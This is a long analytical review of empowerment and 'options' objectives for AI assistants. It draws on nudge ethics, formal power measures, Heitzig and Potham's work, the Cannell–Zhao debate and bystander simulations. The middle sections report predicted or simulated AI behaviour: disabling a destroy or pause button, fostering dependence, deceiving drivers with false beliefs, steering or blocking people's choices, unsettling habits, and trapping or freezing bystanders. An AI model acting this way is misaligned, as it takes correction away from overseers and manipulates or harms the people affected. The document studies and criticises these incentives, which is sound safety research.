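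Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that keeping a person's options open is not enough to protect their autonomy. They distinguish freedom, meaning which alternatives a person can choose, from autonomy, meaning the person's control over their own "evaluations and deliberation". A nudge leaves freedom almost untouched but can reduce autonomy, because the person's choice then partly reflects the tactics of whoever designed the nudge. Collins quotes the paper at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018).

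Hausman and Welch compare two employers. One sets up a voluntary retirement plan, which gives employees a new option. The other uses what it knows about people's limited decision-making to design a plan that raises their future contributions. Hausman and Welch object to the second employer's use of people's weaknesses. An options objective rewards the first employer's plan but assigns no value to whatever the second gains from using those weaknesses.

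Hausman and Welch think that a hidden influence can be worse than an open restriction. If subliminal messages worked, they would consider a government that used them on television to get people to brush their teeth a greater threat to liberty, in a broad sense, than one that fined drivers for not wearing seat belts. A driver who reluctantly puts on a seat belt has still made a choice, though from a smaller set. Counting options would reverse this ranking, since the fine makes one option worse and the messages remove nothing.

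Gingerich (2015), in *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*, separates philosophers' worry about what nudges do to people's ability to deliberate from their worry about the relationship nudges create between a government and its citizens. A machine that works for a company can raise both worries, even if each nudge is trivial.

There is also a good case in defence of nudges. Influencing people's choices is often unavoidable; a cafeteria, for example, has to put some dish first. Hausman and Welch accept that shaping choices must be permissible when nobody can avoid it. They also accept that some nudges help people think, such as a cooling-off period after a purchase or a rule that everyone must make an active choice. They admit, too, that people who try to persuade by argument may succeed because of a soft smile or an air of authority instead. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine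 goes further, arguing that critics and defenders of nudges share a mistaken view of how the mind works, and that on a better view nudging is not necessarily manipulative, disrespectful or a threat to autonomy.

Hausman and Welch reply that the aim still matters, because deliberately shaping people's choices imposes one agent's will on another, even if those choices would have been just as distorted without the nudge. They liken exploiting flaws in people's judgement to using force, threats or false information, because each replaces the person's judgement with someone else's.

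This reply is less of a problem for a pure options objective than for a mixed one. A machine that passes the fixed-options test has no preference about what the person chooses, so although it must list one train first, it has no reason to pick a particular one. The order may still sway the person, as alphabetical order might. If a task reward is added, the order serves someone's purpose, and Hausman and Welch's objection applies in full. If the influence is also hidden and bad for the person, it meets the usual definition of manipulation.

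### Options the person doesn't know about

Suppose the person choosing a train has never heard of the fourth one. Their empowerment is still 2 bits, because capacity measures how what a person could do affects what would follow. What they know, notice or believe comes before the action, so the formula leaves it out. A machine maximising capacity therefore has no reason to mention the fourth train, since, as Heitzig and Potham point out, it "would not model human beliefs".

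Effective empowerment is lower if the person never takes the fourth train, but it is equally low whether they don't know about the train or know about it and don't want it.

Goal-attainment power can reflect the problem because it includes a model of how the person would act on each goal. A person who doesn't know about the fourth train can't plan to take it. If that goal has a capability of 0 and the other three have a capability of 1, the person's power is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Telling them about the train raises their power to 2 bits, so the machine has a reason to tell them.

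Heitzig and Potham use the same reasoning to predict two other helpful behaviours. A machine that can make binding commitments would make them, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. It would also sometimes ask people to confirm an order. In their example, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and each step of delay brings a 1% loss. By their formula, asking for one confirmation raises the person's capability from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking for a second lowers it slightly. A machine that maximised capacity would have no reason to make commitments or ask for confirmation, though a confirmation step gives people the kind of second chance Hausman and Welch approve of.

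Goal-attainment power can also count against a default, depending on why the default works. In the train example, preselecting A raised its share from 25% to 70%. One explanation is that people want each train equally often, but 60% of those who want another train fail to notice the preselection and end up with A. Their capability for each of the other trains is then 0.4, and with $\zeta = 2$ their power is

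$$\log_2\big(1 + 3 \times 0.4^2\big) = 0.57 \text{ bits}$$

compared with 2 bits for the plain list. Now a large enough weight does stop the nudge. If each bit is worth more than about 0.94 points, the assistant does better with the plain list.

Another explanation is that the default made people prefer A, perhaps because they took it as a recommendation. Anyone who still wanted another train could easily have chosen it, so every capability is 1 and power is 2 bits with or without the default. The same 70% of people take A, but this time the measure shows no loss of power.

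It may be impossible to say which explanation is right. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that calling a choice flawed requires a standard of correctness. Thaler and Sunstein use the preferences people would have without errors, but Hausman argues that this conflicts with the finding in behavioural economics that people have no stable ranking of their alternatives. Goal-attainment power doesn't require a machine to know which goal a person has, but it does require a model that distinguishes failing to pursue a goal from no longer having it. A company that profits from the default would find it more convenient to conclude that the person no longer has the goal.

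Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, measures influence without deciding between such explanations. In Oberman's model, an adviser can only talk, and the person is always free to ignore it. With probability $\varepsilon$ the person does what the adviser says, and otherwise they do what they would have done anyway. Their power is what they can guarantee whatever the adviser says:

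$$W_u(x,\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\; V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon)$$

Suppose a person can take any of four trains, cares only about catching one of them, and follows advice 30% of the time. The worst possible adviser would send them to another train whenever they follow advice, so they can guarantee catching the one they want only 70% of the time. All four trains are still running, so the person's empowerment, measured as the capacity from their actions to the train they catch, is still 2 bits. Oberman rejects empowerment for this purpose because one can't use it to calculate the gap between what the person could originally attain and what they attain now.

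This guarantee also passes the fixed-options test, since it assumes the best policy and the worst messages, whatever either party actually does. As an objective, it would give an assistant a reason to make people rely on it less. But it treats trust in a good adviser as a loss of power, just like trust in a bad one. Oberman defends this with the republican idea of freedom, on which a person is unfree if someone *could* interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form a plan of their own, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. Rational persuasion often works like that, so the measure can't distinguish it from the kind of influence Hausman and Welch object to.

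Measuring what people know brings back some of the inference that options objectives were meant to avoid, because to register that a person hasn't heard of a train, a machine needs a model of what that person has heard of. It also adds a path to the causal diagram, from the machine's decision through the person's beliefs to the machine's reward. Capacity has no such path, so it gives a machine no reason to inform or mislead people. Goal-attainment power gives a machine a reason to correct a false belief that keeps someone from their goals, but also a reason to encourage a false belief that helps someone attain them.

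## What new reasons to interfere does aiming at options create?

A machine that plans ahead usually adds up a person's options over time, which gives it a reason to draw the person towards choices that leave more options for later.

Suppose someone has to move permanently to either a city flat or a remote cottage. In the city they could do any of eight things each day, which gives 3 bits of empowerment. At the cottage they could do either of two, which gives 1 bit. The machine adds up the person's daily empowerment, counting each day 0.9 times as much as the day before. From tomorrow on, the city adds 27 bits to the total and the cottage adds 9.

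The machine therefore gains 18 bits if the person picks the city. It could try to persuade them, and each ten percentage points it added to the chance of the city would raise its expected score by 1.8 bits. It could also make the cottage unavailable. That would remove the choice between two homes, which loses 1 bit today, but the machine would still gain overall if the chance of the person picking the cottage was more than 1 in 18, because the choice of home counts only once and its consequences count every day. Any measure that scores the city higher creates the same incentives, as long as the machine adds up the scores.

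Franzmeyer and colleagues saw this in simulation, where helpers kept another agent out of the dead end that held its apple. Helpers with a short horizon did this when they gave a lot of weight to later counts (a discount factor of 0.7 instead of 0.1). A longer horizon prevented it, probably because an agent then has time to walk into a dead end and out again, so being inside one hardly lowers the count. A longer horizon would not help with the cottage, since nobody moves back.

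A designer could instead give later counts very little weight. That would remove most of the gain from steering, but also most of the reason to prepare anything for the person, such as holding a door open.

If the machine uses a rough stand-in for empowerment, dangerous states can score well. Du and colleagues used the spread of outcomes from random actions, and a reviewer of their paper asked how a wheelchair using this measure would behave. Crossing through traffic could leave the user in many different states, while using a pedestrian crossing nearly always leaves them on the other side of the road, so the wheelchair might score the route through traffic higher.

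### Choices meant to close options

People sometimes want fewer options. On LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, Stephen Zhao gave the examples of a tourist who takes a submarine deep into the ocean and an environmentalist who volunteers to be tied to a tree in a protest. Both deliberately give up most of their options for a while. A machine that aimed to increase their total empowerment would have a reason to keep the tourist ashore and untie the protester. As evidence, Zhao pointed to the Lunar Lander copilot, which kept the craft hovering when its objective gave empowerment too much weight.

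As one remedy, Zhao considered a machine that increases a person's options by default and switches to inferring their goals when it detects that they mean to commit to something. Zhao expected this to create new problems. One is that the machine would have to tell a firm decision from a mistake, even though it would score higher by treating the decision as a mistake.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) calculated how strong the reason to block a choice can be. In their example, a machine can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. The pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. If the person can otherwise attain 100 goals, and each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the machine hands over the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at any step is below about one in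 a million.

Most people would want the machine to withhold that pill. But the same calculation would apply to a lifelong monastic vow if the machine's model implied that the vow left the person only one attainable goal.

### Would more options serve almost any values?

Zhao was replying to Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an essay arguing that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and only has to empower people. People with very different aims all do better with more health, wealth, knowledge and influence, an idea called instrumental convergence. Cannell claims that the agreement becomes nearly complete for anyone who plans far enough ahead. In symbols, the claim is roughly

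$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1}\,\text{plan}\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t P(w_t)\Big) \;\approx\; \lim_{\gamma \to 1}\,\text{plan}\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t V(w_t)\Big)$$

where $w_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V$ is how much the person values it, and $P$ is how much power it gives them. "Plan" means the best course of action for the sum in brackets. As the discount $\gamma$ approaches 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present, and the best plan for gaining power becomes the best plan for the person's values. The machine could then ignore $V$.

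Empowerment objectives are attractive because models of human values can be wrong and values change, so errors build up over time. Cannell argues that the values furthest from empowerment are also the most likely to drift, so building them permanently into a machine could be disastrous.

The mathematical support is weaker than the claim. Franzmeyer and colleagues describe a 2019 proof by Turner and colleagues that, under certain symmetry conditions, an action that leads to more possible futures is the best one for most possible reward functions. The proof doesn't show that this holds for any particular reward function, and a person who wants to live in the cottage may be an exception.

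Planning far ahead can also mean that power is never used, and power is useful only if someone eventually uses it. Suppose savings grow by 5% a year, and a person's satisfaction is proportional to what they spend. With a yearly discount factor of $\gamma$, waiting a year multiplies the value of that satisfaction by $1.05\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is above about 0.952, waiting another year is always better, so the savings are never spent. The plan for power and the plan for satisfaction agree here, but the person gets nothing under either.

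In the comments on Cannell's essay, Charlie Steiner objected that an AI that only wanted people to be powerful would oppose their using that power, since that could deplete it. Its best strategy, he argued, would be to persuade or alter them to want power as an end in itself. Cannell agreed that empowerment always favours the long term. He proposed that the AI learn people's short-term values directly and use empowerment only for the long term, which is why the essay's title includes the word "almost".

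Cannell also argued that much apparent spending is an exchange of one asset for another. The submarine tourist, for instance, trades money for a good story, which is a social asset. This argument justifies the trip only if the story increases the tourist's power more than anything else the money could buy, and the tourist may not care about the story.

Cannell replied that a machine that increases someone's ability to reach their goals has no reason to change those goals, though it may have a reason to make the person discount the future less. According to the essay, "using some clever words to influence humans towards greater future empowerment" would also be an easy gain. This concedes much of Steiner's point. In the example of the two homes, a machine would gain the full 18 bits by making a cottage-lover patient enough to prefer the city.

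Another commenter asked how the formula would distinguish an AI that spends Monday gathering resources for someone from one that spends Monday making that person want power more. Cannell answered that an AI more capable than people would do better to create wealth itself than to brainwash someone into creating it. This answer rests only on which method works better, so it gives no protection where persuasion is easier.

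The sharpest disagreement was about someone who decides to die after 500 years of life. Cannell accepted that a machine optimising only for that person's empowerment would never want them to give up, but argued that any fully aligned AI would also prevent suicide. Zhao considered this the clearest case of empowerment conflicting with what a person wants, and concluded that empowerment is not safe to maximise.

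One objection applies mainly to channel capacity. A commenter imagined an AI that forces someone to sit at a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. The person's empowerment would be enormous by this measure, although they couldn't aim for any outcome. Goal-attainment power would not reward the box, because it depends on whether the person can reach their goals.

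### Unsettling a habit

Effective empowerment depends on what people actually do, which gives a machine that maximises it a different reason to interfere. The machine can increase it by disturbing habits, such as that of the driver who takes one road 90% of the time and another 10%.

The gain is steepest for the most settled habits. If $p$ is the share of trips on the less-used road, the score changes with $p$ at the rate

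$$\frac{d\mathcal{E}}{dp} = \log_2\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Moving the driver from 10% to 20% adds 0.25 bits, but moving them from 40% to 50% adds only 0.03. A machine with limited influence would therefore gain the most by disturbing whatever people do most reliably, perhaps taking a medicine every morning.

Telling the driver where to go might not increase the machine's reward. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* rewards the machine according to how much the person's action adds to what one could already predict from the state and the machine's own action. If the machine recommends the coast road and the driver always complies, the driver's action adds nothing. The machine gains more by leaving the driver undecided, for instance by casting doubt on the usual road. The score would also rise if the driver discovered that they liked both roads equally, which is harmless, but the measure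 can't distinguish this from doubt the machine has caused.

Another reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues, for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, raised a related worry in 2020: an assistant's actions can change how a person behaves, so an overly aggressive assistant, perhaps one that puts too much weight on empowerment, could end up manipulating people. Du and colleagues' measure simulates random actions and ignores habits, so it gave their assistant no direct reason to disrupt them. The warning applies more strongly to effective empowerment, which came four years later.

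No published experiment appears to have shown a machine unsettling someone's habits, but existing experiments were unlikely to reveal this. Franzmeyer and colleagues rewarded helpers for the entropy of the leader's next action, but froze the leader's policy before training the helpers. A helper therefore couldn't change the leader's habits, though it could put the leader in situations where the leader behaved less predictably.

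In those conditions, unpredictability was a good sign. In the apple-picking game, the leader's entropy was 55% of the maximum and its normalised reward was 94% when its partner cooperated, compared with 19% and 4% when its partner moved at random. People keep learning, so the same reward might affect them differently.

A designer could score a person using the habits they had before the machine arrived, so that the machine would gain nothing by changing those habits. The machine would then also ignore anything the person had learned since.

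### What would a machine that maximises human power do?

Heitzig and Potham give the most detailed account of how a machine with an options objective would behave. Their machine *softly maximises* long-term human power: it is more likely to take higher-scoring actions but doesn't always take them. In their 2026 paper, a parameter $\beta_r$ sets how strongly it favours those actions. If $\beta_r$ is 5 and one action scores 1 bit more than another, the machine is $2^5$, or 32, times as likely to take the higher-scoring one.

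Their predictions have different kinds of support:

| Predicted behaviour | Support |
|---|---|
| Offers a limited menu | Proof, for one person who chooses once |
| Asks for confirmation | Proof and numerical calculation, for one person with two possible goals and a machine that ignores later power |
| Makes binding commitments | Proof, for one perfectly rational person |
| Allows people to pause it but disables its destroy button | Proof and numerical calculation, for one person who presses each button at a fixed rate |
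| Gives people false beliefs about one another | Conjecture, with a worked example for two people |
| Gains more power than the people it serves | Conjecture, with a worked example |
| Makes people depend on it | Conjecture only |
| Fetches a key, opens a door and moves aside | Observed in five simulated runs |

### Shorter menus and repeated questions

The proved results mostly describe a machine that allows for human error, but some of them also give it a reason to withhold or delay something. People make more mistakes with longer menus, so the best menu has a limited length:

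$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

Here $\beta$ is the person's rationality (how reliably they pick what they want), and $\zeta$ is the exponent that favours dependable options. With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the machine would offer about 19 options.

With 19 options, this person would get the one they wanted only 53% of the time. A more reliable person would do no better, because the machine would keep adding options until they too were right only about half the time. With $\zeta = 10$, the best menu for the first person has two options, and they pick correctly 95% of the time. The formula gives the number of options but not which ones to leave out, so someone who wanted one that was left out might have no way to get it. Letting people ask for the full list would solve much of this.

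How reliably people choose can also vary with their situation. Heitzig and Potham note that a machine that accounts for this has an incentive to create situations in which people choose more reliably. It might encourage someone to rest before a decision, or press them to stop drinking.

The machine would also ask people to confirm their orders. For the person who gives the wrong command 10% of the time, the 2026 paper recommends one confirmation and the 2025 paper recommends two. The 2025 formula leaves out the delay from the first round of questions, and this small difference in the model changes the answer. More patient people would face more questions. If they discount each step of delay by 0.01% instead of 1%, the 2026 formula gives three confirmations.

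These figures are for a machine that ignores how much power people will have later. A machine that values this power has another reason to ask again about an irreversible order, because the person can still choose either way until they confirm it. It would therefore ask more often than the person's mistakes justify. Heitzig and Potham expect it to obey eventually, since people can't achieve their goals if their orders never take effect.

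The prediction about commitments is more welcome. In an example from the 2025 paper, a person wants either A or B, and the machine can offer two buttons. If it commits to what each button does, a perfectly rational person can get whichever they want, so their power is 1 bit. If it just does A, their power is 0 bits. If it responds to the buttons but keeps their meaning secret, the person has to guess, and with $\zeta = 2$ their power is −1 bit. The machine therefore labels the buttons, without needing to know which result the person wants.

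To get this behaviour, Heitzig and Potham have the machine assume that people expect the worst from any action it hasn't ruled out. They say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not for realism. The machine's model of people is therefore deliberately wrong, which could mislead it elsewhere, for instance about how people behave when they already trust it.

### Pausing, destroying and depending on the machine

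In the model of the pause and destroy buttons, a person has $y$ bits of power with the machine's help and $x$ bits without it. A working pause button adds 1 bit, because the person can choose whether to pause the machine, and a working destroy button adds another. But the person loses the machine's help for a while after pressing pause, and permanently after pressing destroy.

When $x$ and $y$ are large, the machine prefers a working pause button to no buttons if

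$$p\,\gamma\,(y-x) < 1$$

where $p$ is the chance that the person pauses it at each step, and $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. Heitzig and Potham calculated a case with $x = 90$, $y = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The machine enabled the pause button if $p$ was below about 1 in 11, but disabled the destroy button unless the person was very unlikely to use it. By their approximation, if the person pauses the machine 5% of the time, it leaves the destroy button working only if it expects less than about one press per 1,000 steps.

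The difference $y - x$ measures how much the person depends on the machine. If this difference grew from 10 bits to 30, the machine would disable even the pause button if it expected to be paused about once every 30 steps or more often. So a machine that becomes indispensable gains a reason to stop people from switching it off.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their machine may refuse to let people destroy it or even pause it. They consider it unclear whether this is undesirable, since the machine would refuse only when refusing increases human power. But the machine calculates that power with its own model. People may well try to stop the machine because they think it is wrong, and if its model is wrong, it can also misjudge how much its help is worth.

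Dependence can also grow because the machine has no reason to prevent it. Suppose the machine can either navigate for someone, which gives them 10 bits of power while it is working and 2 when it isn't, or teach them the way, which gives them 9 and 7. If it maximises their average power, it will navigate if it assumes that it will always work, and teach if it expects to be out of action more than a sixth of the time.

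Heitzig and Potham propose building in such an expectation by making the machine plan as though it could break down at any step. They suggest a breakdown rate higher than the machine's discount rate, which is 1% per step in the button example. This should also make the machine protect itself less, because less is lost when something that will soon break anyway is destroyed. By the same approximation, even a 1% chance of permanent breakdown at each step would roughly double the rate of destroy presses it tolerates, to about 1 in 500.

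In another version, the machine plans for the possibility that it will become corrupted and start to minimise human power. A working destroy button would then protect people, so the machine should have more reason to leave it enabled.

The machine may also gain power that it was not seeking. In an example from the 2025 paper, it opens boxes of switches, and each switch controls some part of the world. Suppose each box holds ten switches, and the person can read the labels on only four. The machine hands over only those four before opening the next box, because handing over switches the person can't use would waste time. After five boxes, the person has 20 switches and the machine has 30. The machine doesn't use its own switches unless that is the only way to get the next box.

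### False beliefs that raise the score

Goal-attainment power depends on what people believe, so a machine can sometimes raise it by deceiving them. Heitzig and Potham give an example with two people, which one can picture as two drivers meeting at a narrow bridge. Each can push ahead or give way, and their chances of getting what they want are as follows:

| | The other driver pushes ahead | The other driver gives way |
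|---|---|---|
| Push ahead | 1/6 | 1 |
| Give way | 1/3 | 3/4 |

Each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. If their expectations are accurate, one pushes ahead and the other gives way. If the machine convinces each driver that the other will push ahead, both give way. With $\zeta = 2$ and the standard extra weight for whoever has less power, this deception raises the drivers' combined score from −3.3 to −1.8 bits.

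Both drivers now have a false belief that the machine gave them on purpose, and the one who would have pushed ahead is worse off. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the better total might justify the deception. But deceiving the driver who is worse off fits the usual definition of manipulation. The machine's objective did not depend on where either driver was going. It favoured their giving way only because that raised the machine's measure of their power.

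The proposed remedy is a penalty that grows with the gap between what people expect of one another and what the machine's model predicts they will do. In this example, a penalty of about 0.75 bits for each deceived driver would cancel the gain. The penalty would also give the machine a reason to share its information about other people's behaviour. But the same penalty might be too small where more power is at stake. It also covers only beliefs about other people, so it wouldn't stop the machine from falsely telling someone that a train is full.

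### When the human model is wrong

All these predictions assume that the machine's model of people is roughly right. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and lead to wishful thinking. Suppose a heavy gate blocks someone's path. Opening it would raise their power, but if the machine's model wrongly implies that they can climb over, the machine will rate their power as already high and have little reason to help. The machine's actions also change the behaviour it is trying to predict. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to look for such failures in the whole system, including the human model and the list of goals.

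Soft maximisation is partly a safeguard against these errors. A machine that always took the highest-scoring action would fully exploit any mistake in its model, while one that chooses less strictly is less likely to push things to an extreme. But it will also sometimes take an action that it correctly scores as terrible. In the box example, if one of the switches would destroy the world, the machine always has some chance of flipping it. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the machine should plan as though it will make more mistakes than it really does, so that it stops opening boxes sooner.

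The 2025 paper also tested the objective in a simulation on a small grid, where a locked door separated a simulated person from the square they wanted to reach. The software first learned how the person would act for each possible goal, which could be any open square. The robot then learned to increase the person's power as calculated from that model. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without information about which square the person wanted.

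The objective can therefore produce a useful sequence of actions that nobody specified. But the grid had only one person, no menu and no pause button, so it couldn't test most of the other predictions. The simulated person also followed the human model that the robot used to calculate its reward, so these runs couldn't show what the robot would do if that model were wrong.

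## Who loses when one person gains options?

People usually share homes, hospitals and roads with others, and a machine that clears a path for one person can block it for another. A *bystander* is someone an assistant affects while it works for somebody else. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested what happens to bystanders when an assistant's reward depends only on its user's options, in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, which they revised in 2026 and renamed *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.

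### A block in the hallway

In these simulations, a user and a bystander each walk across a grid to a goal. Each earns a separate reward and both can stand on the same goal square, so they aren't competing. Only the assistant can move the blocks on the grid. It doesn't see either person's goal, and it learns by trial and error to increase the user's empowerment.

In one layout, the user starts trapped in a corner, and the bystander has to leave through a narrow hallway. The assistant learns to push a block into the hallway, which gives the user more room but shuts the bystander in. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside and left the block alone. The assistant could also have pulled the block back afterwards, but it never did, because the bystander's options had no effect on its reward.

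Yang and colleagues got the same result when they replaced empowerment with the variance proxy of Du and colleagues, or with the count or entropy of reachable states that Franzmeyer and colleagues used. An assistant that could push blocks but not pull them helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much. In another layout, the assistant had no body, but it could move any block and freeze the bystander for four steps. It froze the bystander more and more often during training, although its reward had no term for the bystander.

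The assistant estimated empowerment by assuming that the user moves at random. This estimate is a lower bound on ordinary empowerment, not on effective empowerment as Yang and colleagues claim. For the driver who always takes the same one of four roads, the estimate is 2 bits, but effective empowerment is 0. The results therefore mostly concern assistants that ignore people's habits.

Yang and colleagues designed these layouts by hand. They also made 110 versions of the hallway layout with the key and goals in different places, and the bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the assistant couldn't close the hallway because the goal was in it. But all 110 versions had the same walls, blocks and starting positions, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

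### How often bystanders lose

The revised study therefore generated 400 new layouts. To decide whether an assistant has harmed the bystander, it compares that assistant with a reference assistant, which in these tests acts at random:

$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference}) - J_B(\text{assistant})$$

$J_B$ is the bystander's empowerment added up over time. The assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is above zero.

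Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when this happens. Call an action a trade-off if, compared with another action available at that moment, it raises the user's long-term empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta$ bits. Suppose the trained assistant makes $\eta$ more of these trade-offs than the reference, and everything else it does differently gives the bystander back at most $\epsilon$ bits. The bystander then ends up worse off if

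$$\eta\,\delta > \epsilon$$

For example, a bystander who gains 1 bit from accidental help still loses overall if three extra trade-offs each take away half a bit. This mostly restates that the bystander loses when the losses exceed the gains. But it does help identify possible sources of harm, such as closing a narrow passage when doing so also benefits the user. Only experiments can show how often a trained assistant makes such choices.

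The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment. The assistants range from one with few abilities to one that can also freeze the bystander. The right-hand column is for an assistant that used goal inference instead.

| Assistant's abilities | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest | 43% | 49% |
| More | 56% | 61% |
| More still | 31% | 58% |
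| Most, including freezing the bystander | 27% | 96% |

With few abilities, the two kinds of assistant did about equally badly, and the difference could be due to chance. With the most abilities, their results were far apart, because freezing the bystander helps an assistant trying to get the user to a goal but rarely helps one trying to increase the user's options. A frozen bystander can't step into the user's path but still takes up a square, so freezing them probably does little to increase the number of places the user could go.

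An assistant with a goal has a reason to freeze people much more often than an empowerment assistant does, which counts in favour of options objectives. The hand-made layout shows that an empowerment assistant will sometimes freeze people too.

Freezing was one of several ways to harm a bystander. Pushing a block could close a passage or cover a goal, and the push could be impossible to undo. An assistant with a body could also stand in the way.

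The low figure of 27% may make the empowerment assistant look better than it is, because the comparison is with a random assistant, which will sometimes freeze people if it can. If the random assistant chose to freeze the bystander one time in ten, the bystander would be frozen about a third of the time, since each freeze lasts four steps. An assistant that left the bystander alone would then seem helpful by comparison. Comparing each assistant with one that does nothing would avoid this problem.

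The generated layouts also differ from typical rooms. The software put the user in a cramped spot, placed blocks around them, and kept the other blocks out of the bystander's way. As a result, the assistant could do a lot for the user, and the bystander had a lot to lose. The percentages show how often bystanders lost something, not how much they lost.

Both simulated people followed a fixed route-planning rule. A real bystander might shout, move the block or switch the assistant off, so the simulations could exaggerate the harm. They could also miss some harm, since real people might start avoiding any room the assistant is in.

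### Rewarding the assistant for both people

An obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the reward:

$$R = \mathcal{E}_{\text{user}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{bystander}}$$

Yang and colleagues call this joint empowerment. Van der Heiden and colleagues used the same name for a different measure, which treats all the agents in a group of machines as a single sender.

Yang and colleagues tested the new assistant in the 106 hallway layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned significantly more reward, but the user earned significantly less than with an assistant that ignored the bystander. In one layout that they show in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

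Yang and colleagues had expected this remedy to fail, so the result is encouraging. They say that how much help a user should give up depends on whose interests the assistant ought to serve, and suggest that an assistant that accepts some loss to its user might fit society's values better.

Some of the harm could be prevented with little or no loss to the user. In the hallway, stepping aside helped the user as much as pushing the block did, so even a very small weight on the bystander's empowerment would make stepping aside the better choice. The size of the weight matters more when helping the user requires taking something from the bystander.

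Users can have their own reasons to want bystanders counted. Yang and colleagues quote Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and researches assistive robots, as saying that people won't use a device regularly unless it also makes the caregiver's life much easier. But an assistant that counts everyone must model what each person can do, which is harder in a busy ward.

Language-model assistants can harm bystanders in ways that examples of blocked hallways don't capture. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants built for one user, describes families in which parents can read their children's prompts and chat histories. This helps parents supervise their children, but the children lose control over conversations that would otherwise be private. The review also describes an assistant that broadcast false claims about someone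 on behalf of a user who was impersonating another person. An assistant would need a much broader model of people's options to detect either kind of loss.

### Adding up power across people

Adding two people's empowerment treats a bit as equally valuable whoever has it. Heitzig and Potham reject this. They start with each person's goal-attainment power, $I_h$, and combine everyone's power into one total:

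$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The number $\xi$ sets how strongly the total favours people with little power. With $\xi = 2$, someone with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, someone with 1 bit adds ¼, and someone with 2 bits adds 1/16. Because of the minus sign, a smaller sum means a higher total.

Suppose four people have 1 bit each, so that each can choose between two goals. The sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, and the total is 0 bits. If one of them loses that bit, that person alone adds 1 to the sum. The other three still add something, however powerful they become, so no gain to them can bring the total back up to 0.

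More generally, gains to $k$ other people who start with 1 bit each can't offset the loss if $k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$. With $\xi = 2$, this limit is three people. If four others each rise from 1 bit to 3, the sum falls from 1.25 to 1.06, so the machine would score the change as an improvement even though one person has lost their only choice. Protecting that person against gains to 1,000 others would require a $\xi$ of about 10.

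Heitzig and Potham describe this as protecting a person's last bit of choice, but the same arithmetic applies at any level if everyone starts equal. If four people can each attain 1,024 goals and one drops to 512, no gain to the other three can offset that loss either. Most people would find that loss much less serious than losing one's only choice.

The formula follows from axioms, several of which concern the people with the least power:

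- It makes no difference which person has which amount of power.
- Adding someone with unlimited power to the population doesn't change the total.
- Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total, as long as their order doesn't reverse.
- Some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset.

Heitzig and Potham also reuse their axiom about equal delays, which leaves only three families of formulas. In two of them, the value of one person's power grows without limit, so a large enough gain to one person could justify any loss to another. Either of the last two axioms in the list rules out both of these families. The axioms require $\xi > 0$ but don't otherwise fix its value.

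The choice of formula can change what an assistant does. The table uses illustrative numbers to compare the total for two people under an equal sum and under Heitzig and Potham's formula with $\xi = 2$.

| What the assistant does | Equal sum | Heitzig and Potham |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the user from 1 bit to 3, and lowers the bystander from 3 to 2 | Rises from 4 to 5 | Rises from 1.91 to 3.68 |
| Raises the user from 3 bits to 6, and lowers the bystander from 2 to 1 | Rises from 5 to 7 | Falls from 3.68 to 2.00 |

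Both methods favour freeing a trapped user even if a bystander who has plenty of options loses some, but only the equal sum favours giving even more to a user who already has the most. For the same reason, Heitzig and Potham expect their machine to divide resources equally between two people, unless concentrating them produces power at a sharply increasing rate.

### Where the weights come from

When $\xi$ is very small, Heitzig and Potham's formula ranks situations by average power, as an equal sum does. When $\xi$ is very large, only the person with the least power matters. A designer therefore has to choose a value of $\xi$ between these extremes, and information about what people can do doesn't determine which value is fair.

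Heitzig and Potham accept this. They call $\xi$ a normative parameter, meaning it expresses a value judgement, and admit that some of their axioms might seem like "extreme desiderata". They defend the strong protection by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea that everyone is entitled to some choices however much others would gain by taking them away. But a right of that kind wouldn't normally lapse when a fourth person would benefit.

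Someone could also reject the axiom that it doesn't matter who has the power. People who hire a carer expect to come first, within limits, and may expect the same from an assistant they have paid for. A nurse's robot that gave every visitor the same weight as the nurse might be fair but not very useful.

Another difficulty with comparing people's power in bits is that if the machine lists more possible goals for one person than for another, the first person will seem more powerful and get less protection.

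The order of the calculation also matters. Heitzig and Potham add up power across people at each moment, and then over time. Suppose every day one of two drivers has 2 bits and the other has none. The score is the same whether they take turns or the same driver always has none. Their appendix describes an alternative that calculates each person's lifetime power before combining people. With $\xi = 2$, this alternative can give a worse score when the same driver always has none. They chose the original order mainly for practical reasons.

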